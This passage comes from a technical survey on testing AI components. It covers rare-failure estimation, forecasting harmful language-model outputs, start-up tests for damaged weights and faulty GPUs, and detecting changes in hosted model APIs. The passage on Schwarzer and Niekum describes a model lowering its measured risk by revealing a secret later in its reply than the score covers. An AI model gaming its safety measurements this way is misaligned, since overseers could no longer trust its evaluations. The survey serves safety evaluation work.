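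The 90% is difficult to justify for a learned component. Good results from an earlier version are some evidence, but retraining may have changed p. When the target is very low, the conclusion also depends almost entirely on the prior. A component with a p of one in a million passes 2,995 demands 99.7% of the time, and one with a p of one in a billion passes almost every time. A test without failures therefore gives the assessor almost no reason to prefer the lower figure.

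### Searching for failures

If failures are concentrated in certain conditions, the developer can test those conditions more heavily. Sahu and Carlan did this for two perception components, one that recognises stop signs and one that finds railway track in images. They checked which combinations of conditions, such as weather and lighting, were missing from the test data, and added noise to images. The components performed worse on the enlarged test sets, which showed that the original sets had missed some weaknesses.

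Checking combinations can be manageable if the developer considers only a few conditions at a time. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 complete combinations but only 405 pairs of values, and each image covers 45 of those pairs. Testing every pair could still miss a blind spot that appears only when three conditions occur together.

The failure rate on a deliberately difficult test set differs from the failure rate on real demands. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that provokes a harmful answer from a language model does not by itself establish how often such failures occur. Importance sampling corrects for the choice of difficult cases by weighting each result by how common the case is in real use, divided by how common it was in the test.

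Suppose a pedestrian steps out in heavy spray in one of every 10,000 demands on an emergency brake, and the brake sometimes fails in those conditions. The developer runs 1,000 simulated demands and puts spray in half of them. The brake fails in 100 of those 500 and in none of the others. To correct for the extra spray, the developer gives each failure a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. The estimated failure rate is then 100/5,000 divided by 1,000, or two in 100,000. With 1,000 ordinary random demands, the chance of seeing even one failure would have been about 2%.

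DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes this approach for adaptive cruise control, which must brake when the car ahead brakes suddenly. Researchers fitted a statistical model to test results to find the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations of speed and distance. They then drew some samples from the dangerous region and some from normal driving, in case the fitted boundary was wrong. From the weighted results they calculated an upper limit on the failure probability. Their estimates settled faster and more steadily than with ordinary random testing, both here and for a small drone. DNV stresses that the limit holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the assumed mix of normal driving is right. In the brake example, if spray is ten times as common as the developer thinks, the failure rate is also about ten times as high.

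*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is the forerunner for language models. Wu and Hilton fed random text of a specified kind to very small models, with one to four layers, and estimated how often a particular word fragment would be the model's top choice. They ran over four billion samples to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for most of these events to appear even once.

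One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the fragment and reweighted them. The other recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to values that would produce the fragment. For example, a method in the second group might split each recorded set of values into two parts and combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into over four billion artificial ones. Both groups did better than ordinary sampling, and the searches did best overall.

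The ranking is less clear for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the searches often found no suitable input and so gave an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous error for a safety test. The recombination method avoids zeros, but it assumes the two parts are independent and tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method usually did better when errors in either direction mattered equally, but the recombination method could be the better choice when underestimates were much worse than overestimates.

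Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers from larger models. They altered the model's internal values to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sampled only from the original model and repeatedly shifted computation towards partly written answers that looked likely to end in failure.

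Angell and colleagues' method needs access to the weights, so most customers of a hosted model cannot use it. It also estimates the failure probability for a single input, so the developer still has to average over a representative set of inputs to estimate b.

### Extrapolating from the worst test scores

A developer can also learn from tests in which nothing fails, if it can measure how close each one came to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, in an attempt to predict the highest such probability among the many queries a model would receive after release.

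Their method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and ranks the queries by score. It then plots the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extends the line. A straight line means that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose −ln p is 10 for the worst query in 100 and 5 for the worst in 1,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.00005 and 0.007. Extending the line gives 2.5 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.25 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of 0.08 and 0.29. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably show no failure, even though the method forecasts that the worst query in 100,000 would fail more than a quarter of the time.

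Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

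To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which may differ from the probability that it would give useful instructions in any wording. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as were tested, and popular models receive far more than that. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same distribution.

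*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two ways the forecast can go wrong. The scores may not continue along a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of input that turns up after release. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A deployment of 1,920 layouts had about three of these, but a test of 96 usually had none, so a line fitted to the ordinary layouts could not account for them.

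When tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt was scored by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. This underestimate seems a more serious warning than the 34% in the earlier study, where a single prompt generated all the queries for a substance. Real users send more varied messages, so a small sample is more likely to leave out the worst kind.

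Angell and colleagues had better results when they used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to forecast the worst case in the full set. But they split the paraphrases at random, so the sample and the remainder probably contained versions of the same questions. A developer can make the test harder by leaving whole topics or languages out of the sample. If the forecast then falls far short for those topics or languages, it would be unwise to extrapolate to a million users.

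Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst scores become easier to predict. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small test group and a large deployment group, and trained the model to reduce the error in forecasts from the test group to the deployment group. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by factors of 14 and about 60, and also reduced the worst-case risk. The largest model they trained this way had 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model could lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by revealing a secret later in its reply when the score covers only the first word. They therefore recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

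## Start-up tests for damaged weights and faulty hardware

After the pre-deployment test, a memory error may change some of the model's weights, or the chip that runs the model may begin to miscalculate. A test at the start of each session can reveal these faults. But a fault may affect only some outputs, so the operator has to choose test inputs that would expose it.

### How a small fault spoils a few outputs

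The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. Computers often store a weight as 32 bits, eight of which set its scale. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the last bit changes it to 0.50000006, while flipping the highest scale bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38.

In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) flipped single bits in the calculations of eight networks. About 15% of the flips corrupted a classifier's output, and about 24% corrupted a driving network's output. One flip changed a steering angle from 157 degrees to −46. Limiting the values inside each network to the range seen in training cut these shares to 0.4% and 2.5%. No start-up test could have found these flips, because each affected a single calculation and then disappeared, whereas a flipped bit in a stored weight stays until someone reloads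 the weights.

Even a badly damaged weight may not change a network's output for most inputs. Many networks replace negative intermediate values with zero, and a weight that multiplies zero makes no difference. For example, a toy network with inputs x1 and x2 might calculate h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), then output 2h1 + 3h2. For the input (3, 1), h1 is 2, h2 is 0 and the output is 4. If a memory error changes the weight 3 to 30, the output for that input is still 4, but the output for (1, 3) changes from 6 to 60.

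Faulty circuits can also give wrong results in only some calculations. If a signal in a chip is stuck at 0, for example, the chip makes errors only when the calculation needs a 1 there. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 GPUs (the processors that run most large models) that had silently corrupted data at ByteDance. They tested four of them on matrix multiplication in six number formats. Each GPU failed in at least one format, but all four gave correct results in the two 16-bit floating-point formats. In another experiment, one GPU made errors only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. An operator who tests a chip in one format and uses it in another could easily miss a fault.

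A digital fingerprint, or hash, of the weight file checks only the stored bytes. The hashing program doesn't perform the model's multiplications, so the hash stays correct when a multiplier is broken. Testing the calculation requires running it. The hash check also misses damage to the copy in the GPU's memory unless the operator hashes that copy too. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) points out that a dishonest provider of a hosted model could also give customers a false hash.

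### Choosing a small set of test inputs

*On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to choose the inputs for such a test. The method is meant for cases where a company buys a trained network as a sealed component and cannot read its weights. The seller supplies a few test inputs with the correct outputs, and the buyer checks that the network still reproduces them.

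The method counts a weight as activated by an input if a tiny change in the weight would change the output. In the toy network, the input (3, 1) activates three of the six weights. The seller first picks the training image that activates the most weights, then the one that activates the most weights not yet covered, and so on. On a small network that recognises objects in photographs, the first 20 images activated 82% of the weights. The next 9,980 added only four percentage points, and about 8% of the weights stayed inactive even when the whole training set was used.

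The seller then makes artificial images to activate the remaining weights, switching to this method once it activates more new weights per image than the training set does. A program starts from a blank image and adjusts the pixels step by step until the part of the network made up of the inactive weights classifies the image in a given category. It makes one image per category. Together, the two methods activated 92% of the weights with 30 images.

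Luo and colleagues then altered the weights of two small image networks with random noise or deliberate attacks, 10,000 times for each kind of change. Fifty test images detected 95–98% of the changes. An older approach, which used images chosen only to activate every neuron (a unit such as h1), detected 83–93% with the same number of images. It can miss a damaged weight between two neurons if no single image activates both.

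Even when a test input activates a damaged weight, the output may change too little to notice. In the toy network, raising the weight of 2 to 2.01 shifts the output by 0.02 for the input (3, 1) but by 0.2 for (30, 10). *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, by He, Zhang and Lee, describes a program that searches for inputs with the largest such shifts. The program starts from an ordinary image and calculates how strongly each output responds to each weight. It squares these responses, adds them up and adjusts the pixels to increase the total, while keeping the image close to the original. From 500 such images, it selects a few that together activate as many neurons as possible.

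Tests of the method covered three kinds of tampering, as well as models compressed to save storage. When the tester could see only the model's top answer, testing with one image missed 2–12% of the tampered models and 49% of the compressed ones. Three images missed at most 0.01% of the tampered models, and eight missed 0.04% of the compressed ones. It took 10 to 100 times as many ordinary images to reach the same miss rates.

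These results may not carry over to hardware faults. The program considered only the weights in the last layer, because all the attacks under study changed that layer, whereas a memory error can affect any layer. He and colleagues also had no false alarms, but only because an intact model always gave the same output for the same input. On a busy server, where rounding varies with the load, an intact model might fail the test because the inputs were chosen for their sensitivity.

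### One input instead of many

Researchers later tried to reduce the test to a single input. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2023) describes such a test for chips that store weights as electrical conductances, which can drift or get stuck. Earlier compact tests for these chips typically needed 16 to 64 inputs.

An image classifier with 1,000 categories gives 1,000 scores for each image. Ahmed and Tahoori adjust one image until the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At each later test, the system runs this image again, calculates the new mean μ and standard deviation σ, and measures the shift as

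ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2.

The shift is zero if nothing has changed. If σ has risen to 1.1 and μ is still 0, the shift is about 0.0097. The system raises an alarm if the shift exceeds a chosen threshold. In one set of tests, lowering the threshold from 0.0001 to 0.0000001 raised the detection rate from about 99% to 100%. With a threshold that low, even slight, harmless variation can trigger an alarm.

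The paper's abstract claims consistent coverage of 100%, but its results include some misses at low fault rates. Most models reached 100% only when at least 0.05% of the bits were wrong. In the smallest ResNet model, which has 11.7 million eight-bit weights, that is about 47,000 flipped bits, so the 100% figure gives little assurance that the test would detect a single flipped bit.

The mean and standard deviation also leave out which category got which score, so neither would change if a fault swapped the scores for two categories. Ahmed and Tahoori add that the method needs about 20 or more output categories, so it would not suit a filter that chooses between "harmful" and "harmless".

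### Four test inputs for each tile of weights

All these methods test the whole model from outside, but Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, build the test into the chip. A systolic array is a grid of small units that multiply inputs by stored weights and pass the running totals down each column. A model has far more weights than the grid can hold, so the chip loads them in blocks called tiles. The sparse version saves work by skipping zero weights. For every four positions, each unit stores at most two non-zero weights and their positions.

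After loading each tile and before starting the real calculation, the chip runs four tests in four clock cycles. Suppose a column has just one unit, with weight 5 in position 2 and weight −3 in position 4.

- In the first test, every input is 1, so the column should output the sum of its weights, 2. The chip adds a stored value of −2 and expects 0.
- In the second, every input is −1 and the chip also feeds −1 into the top of the column. The output should be −3, which in binary has a 0 wherever 2 has a 1, and the reverse. The chip adds 2 and expects −1. Because every output bit should take both values across the two tests, a bit stuck at either value will show up in one of them.
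- In the third, the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The output should be 2 × 5 + 4 × (−3), or −2, and the chip adds 2 and expects 0. If a fault makes the unit use position 1 instead of position 2, the result is −5.
- The fourth uses the same inputs but forces neighbouring columns to select different positions in turn. A fault in the circuits that carry inputs across the grid then produces an error in every fourth column.

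The tests use the weights already in the grid, so the chip doesn't have to reload them afterwards. In simulations of an eight-by-eight grid of units running three image networks, the tests added 0.5–2% to the running time and 3% to the grid's area. Peltekis and colleagues simulated a stuck circuit at each point in the design, one at a time, and the tests detected 94.1–94.3% of these faults. Coverage rises as the chip loads more tiles, because each tile has different weights. For one network, it was 88.7% after the first layer and had almost stopped rising after the seventh.

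Fault coverage cannot reach 100%, because four fixed inputs and the model's own weights don't exercise every path through the circuits. Most of the undetected faults were inside the multipliers. Peltekis and colleagues argue that a passed test still makes it very likely that the array will calculate the current tile correctly, since a fault on a path that these weights never use can do no harm. This seems somewhat optimistic, because the test inputs range only from −1 to 4, while the real ones can be any 16-bit integer. A fault that appears only with large inputs could go undetected and still spoil the result. Peltekis and colleagues plan to add a few random inputs to test more of the multipliers' circuits.

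### Measuring coverage by injecting faults

All of these detection rates come from fault injection. An engineer inserts a fault into a working system, runs the test and records whether the output is wrong. After repeating this with many faults, the engineer divides the number detected by the number injected.

The table shows this for the toy network, with each of its six weights set to zero in turn. The correct outputs are 4 for the test input (3, 1) and 6 for (1, 3).

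| Weight set to zero | Output for (3, 1) | Output for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 in h1 | 0 | 6 |
| x2 in h1 | 6 | 8 |
| x1 in h2 | 7 | 9 |
| x2 in h2 | 4 | 0 |
| h1 in the output | 0 | 6 |
| h2 in the output | 4 | 0 |

Each input alone detects four of the six faults, a coverage of 67%, and the two together detect all six. If the chip's multiplier instead returns 0 whenever a product exceeds 10, both tests still pass because neither involves a product that large. But for the input (7, 1), the network then outputs 0 instead of 12. The 100% coverage applies only to zeroed weights, not to this multiplier fault.

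If a test detects all of 1,000 randomly chosen faults, the engineer can be 95% confident that it would detect at least 99.7% of faults drawn in the same way. But real faults may differ from the injected ones, and injecting more of the same kind would not show whether they do. The published coverage figures are also hard to compare because the studies injected different kinds of faults, so the test with 94% coverage may well be better than the one with 100%. Luo and colleagues injected noise and attacks, Peltekis and colleagues injected single stuck circuits, and Ahmed and Tahoori, at their higher fault rates, flipped thousands of bits at once.

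Such experiments often flip single bits, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) suggests that single flips may not be typical. The study used over three million simulator hours to inject faults into the circuits of a modern GPU design. Of the resulting errors that flipped bits, only a minority flipped a single bit. Other faults turned results into zero, infinity or an invalid number, and errors often appeared in regular patterns across neighbouring results. A test that does well against scattered single flips could do better or worse against these errors.

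### Testing whole fleets

Large data centres have so many chips that silent miscalculations become routine. Zheng and colleagues cite a report from Meta that training runs on 16,000 GPUs had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. Silent data corruption caused about 1.4% of these failures, or roughly one every eight days. Google sees a case every one to two weeks in its own clusters of AI chips.

The effects are easy to mistake for something else. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected such faults into GPU calculations while training language models. Some faults behaved like harmless rounding noise, while others made the model's error jump suddenly or stopped it from improving. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues studied real defects by comparing training on healthy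 machines with training on machines that a cloud operator had withdrawn because of this fault.

Operators can look for bad chips by taking machines out of service for long diagnostic tests, or by running short checks beside live work. The first approach is slow and misses many faults. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that such diagnostics have a detection rate of about 70% and that identifying one faulty GPU takes over eight hours. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests caught fewer than 40% of defective GPUs. The gap is surprising because both papers come largely from ByteDance. It may reflect different tests, since Lei and colleagues refer mainly to the chip maker's diagnostic suite and Zheng and colleagues to repeated matrix multiplications. Neither figure can include defective GPUs that nobody found, so both may overstate how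 many the tests catch.

Many of these faults are intermittent as well as selective. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, a tester would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each defective GPU, the share of replays with an error ranged from all of them to one in 100 million. There were no warning signs in temperatures, clock speeds or counts of memory errors.

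A single test before installation is not enough either, because it caught only a quarter of the cases in Zheng and colleagues' records. Another quarter appeared within two months of installation, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. The chip maker's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU starts making errors, it usually makes more of them over time, so repeated tests are increasingly likely to find it.

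Checks that run alongside live work use the real calculations as test inputs. Lei and colleagues' system does this partly with checksums. Suppose a GPU multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The system can get the same sums with less computation by adding up the rows of the second matrix, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by those sums. This gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the sums differ by more than rounding would explain, the system repeats the calculation when the GPU is idle and reports a fault only if the repeat confirms it. It also compares results that training already calculates twice.

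During 35 million GPU-hours, this system found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and slowed training by 0.86%. Other methods found only one more case in the same jobs. The second kind of check relies on calculations that are repeated during training. A model in use does not repeat them, so this check would not work there, but the matrix checksum could.

When an error is suspected, Zheng and colleagues' system splits the cluster in half, runs the same data through both halves and compares hashes of their intermediate results. This narrows the search to a group of GPUs within hours. Engineers can then resume training without that group and find the faulty GPU separately. The system has dealt with 40 incidents. Checking after every operation added 684% to the running time, while checking only when GPUs exchange results added about 4%. On two defective GPUs, heavy monitoring reduced the error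 rate, probably because it changed the timing.

For someone who runs a single server, these findings favour a start-up test that runs the deployed model in its usual number format on realistic inputs over a general stress test. Thirteen faulty GPUs in 35 million hours is roughly 0.3% of GPUs a year, or 2.6% a year for a server with eight. If a daily start-up test finds 70% of these faults and a yearly full test finds the rest, the coverage formula implies that the server has a hidden hardware fault about 0.4% of the time, or 0.8% if the daily test finds only 40%. The chance of a wrong answer on a given demand is lower, because most faulty GPUs still calculate most results correctly. The fault rate comes from GPUs under the constant heavy load of training, and a lightly used server may age more slowly.

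## Testing whether the component is still the one that was evaluated

A developer who repeated a 2,995-demand evaluation every morning would send over a million test demands a year. Running the long evaluation once and then a change test before each use takes much less testing. The old results still apply unless the component has changed, in which case someone has to repeat at least part of the evaluation.

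A change test can't replace the evaluation, because it doesn't detect faults the component had from the start. A detected change also isn't necessarily a failure. When a provider moves a model to newer chips, the model's scores may shift slightly without any answer getting worse.

Operators who run a model on their own hardware can test the chips, and can hash the weights, system prompt and settings and compare the results with stored values. Customers of a hosted model see little more than its replies. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model kept the name GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had evaluated it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

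### Identifiers and signatures from the provider

One of OpenAI's older programming interfaces returns a code called system_fingerprint with each reply. OpenAI says the code identifies the configuration that handled the request, and has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign of change. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. Each request used the same prompt, account and random seed, with the temperature set to zero.

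The replies under each name carried between 37 and 223 different codes. Four of the six names included a date, which is supposed to fix the version. The most stable of these, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, had 37 codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of replies. Two random replies from those two months would therefore carry different codes at least 81% of the time. A customer who treated every new code as a change would get constant alarms.

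The counts show that the code doesn't work as a test for model changes. The models may not have changed 37 to 223 times, because the code may vary with the hardware or serving software while the weights stay the same. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on. It now lists the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer interface.

Hardware attestation would give customers a more reliable identifier. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software cannot tamper with. At start-up, the provider commits to the weights and serving configuration, and the hardware ties a signing key to them. The environment signs each reply with that key. The customer checks the signature and compares the accompanying attestation report with the one from the evaluation. Any change in the configuration produces a different report,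 and the provider does not have to reveal the weights.

The customer still has to trust the provider to set up the environment correctly and operate it honestly. Attestation gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole signing system. Ristea and Mavroudis add that commercial use would require hardware support, extensive engineering and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI. Customers cannot introduce any of this themselves. The precision of attestation could also be a nuisance, because if a provider rotates through dozens of configurations, the evaluator must approve each one or accept an alarm whenever a request reaches a new one.

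A provider could instead supply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a reply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such system takes several minutes to generate its proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow for ordinary use.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Customers can also look for changes in the model's behaviour without the provider's help. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments, and some services return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each step. OpenRouter is a gateway to many providers, and each model served by a given provider is called an endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities. Log-probabilities contain much more information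 than the chosen token. For example, after an update, a model may still begin its reply with "The" even though the probability of that word has fallen from 61% to 60%.

Identical requests can return slightly different log-probabilities because of rounding on busy servers, so the customer can't just check whether two sets are equal. Chauvin and colleagues' method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and repeats this N times in each of two periods. It averages each token's log-probability over each period, giving a_i and b_i for token i. With m tokens, the test statistic is

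S = (|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_m − b_m|)/m.

If a reply leaves out a token that appears in others, the method gives that token the lowest value in the reply, since its true value cannot be higher.

A permutation test then estimates how likely chance is to produce such a difference. Suppose one token has readings of −0.98, −1.00 and −1.02 in the first period and −1.08, −1.10 and −1.12 in the second. The averages differ by 0.10. There are 20 ways to divide the six readings into two groups of three, and only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With ten readings in each period there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value can be as low as about 0.00001. In practice, a program tries a random sample of the divisions.

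To measure the sensitivity of log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They trained some on a few extra examples, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They compared the method with two others. One tracks changes in accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, Model Equality Testing, collects 50-token replies to 25 prompts and tests whether replies from different periods differ more than replies from the same period.

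The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the smallest share of removed weights at which a method scored at least 0.9.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling | Smallest removal detected well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | 1/1,024 of the weights |
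| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | 1/16 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 | 1/2 |

The first two methods differ more clearly in price than in AUC, where their confidence intervals overlap. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the full set of weights. In one small model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training.

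The $0.14 a year covers one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Each comparison in the benchmark used ten readings from each period, so collecting a new set at that rate takes ten hours. A customer who wanted ten new readings every hour would pay about $1.40 a year, and the other two methods would also cost ten times as much.

A customer must also choose a threshold for raising an alarm, because the AUC does not specify one. With 8,760 hourly tests a year and a significance level of 5%, an unchanged model would set off about 438 false alarms.

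### Changes on live services

Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter threshold when they monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers hourly for over four months. They compared adjacent windows of 24 readings and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule would miss many of the small changes the method caught in the benchmark.

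The 29 endpoints showed 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an evaluation has about a 19% chance of being out of date after three months. The rate varied between providers, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks and 1.9 at Lambda to none at OpenAI. OpenAI's endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be more stable.

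No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some of the changes may have been harmless. At one endpoint run by Chutes, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens.

Log-probability tracking detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 system_fingerprint codes for the same version the following spring. The periods don't overlap, but the contrast suggests that many of the codes mark differences with little effect on the output.

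The 0.86 is therefore only a rough guide to λ, the rate of dangerous faults used in the formulas for test intervals. It includes harmless changes but leaves out subtle ones, as well as faults in parts of the system that the letter "x" never reaches. For example, if a provider runs its harm filter as a separate program, switching the filter off would not alter the log-probabilities.

Providers can also make the method harder to use. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface. That could raise the annual cost of sending one request an hour from $0.14 to about $1.70. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the one-letter prompts and answer them with the old model, though customers might discover this by comparing those answers with others.

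### Inputs on the border between two answers

Most endpoints return no log-probabilities, so their customers have to detect changes from the output tokens alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely.

Suppose two tokens are well ahead of the rest, and the first leads the second by a score of Δ. At temperature T, the model picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)). If they are tied, it picks each half the time. Now suppose an update raises Δ from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's share rises only from 50% to 50.2%, and a customer would need many thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its share rises to 99.995%, and the second token almost never appears. If the first token had already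 led by 1, the model at this lower temperature would have picked it almost every time before and after the update.

The information each reply provides about a small change is proportional to p(1 − p)/T², where p is the first token's probability and T is the temperature. When two tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is always 1/4, so the information grows without limit as T approaches zero. When one token has a clear lead Δ, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−Δ/T), which outweighs the growth of 1/T², so the information falls to zero.

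Computers round the scores, so nearly equal ones can become exact ties, which in theory should almost never happen. Slight variations on the server then decide which token is chosen. The method, called B3IT, finds inputs with such ties by sending random short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Three tries reveal an even two-way tie 75% of the time. The customer then collects 50 reference replies for each of five border inputs, and three new replies for each at every later check.

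The simplest test raises an alarm if any answer appears in the reference replies but not the new ones, or the reverse. With k equally likely answers, n_1 reference replies and n_2 new ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^(n_1) + k(1 − 1/k)^(n_2).

For a two-way tie with 50 reference replies and three new ones, this comes to 25%, the chance that all three new replies are the same. Eight new replies would bring it below 1%. Missed changes are much less of a problem. If an update leaves only one of the two answers, the test misses the change only if all 50 reference replies gave that answer, which has a probability of (1/2)^50.

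Chauvin and colleagues instead average a distance over the five inputs, so that three replies per input are enough. The distance for each input is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer. If the old split between two answers was even, three identical replies give 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. An unchanged model averages 0.25. It reaches 0.5 only if all five inputs give three identical replies by chance, which should happen in about one check in 1,000 if the replies are independent. Replies sent at the same moment may share server conditions and agree more often, which would cause more false alarms.

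On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, and 0.87 for models with just one step of extra training. The best competing method that uses only tokens, Model Equality Testing at a temperature of zero, reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The $2.20 covers a complete check of 15 requests every hour, so it is fairer to compare it with the $1.40 that log-probability tracking costs for ten new readings an hour than with the $0.14.

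Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints and found at least one on 73% of them after trying 1,000 prompts. The share rose to 78% with 2,000 prompts and extra tokens for models that reason before answering. The method could not work on two endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

A separate trial of 53 endpoints, checked daily for 23 days, found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who missed the announcement would have kept using the old name while getting answers from a model that nobody had evaluated for the job.

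Eight changes in that time is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about one to five, and the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules. A change counted here only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. That rule suits research, but an operator who followed it would have an exposure time of at least four days. An operator who has to decide before today's session must rely on a single check and accept more false alarms.

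### Checking a relay service

Log-probability tracking and B3IT compare a service with its own past behavior. Someone who buys access through a relay, a company that resells other providers' models, also needs to know whether the relay served the right model from the start. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that compares the relay with a trusted source, usually the model maker's own service.

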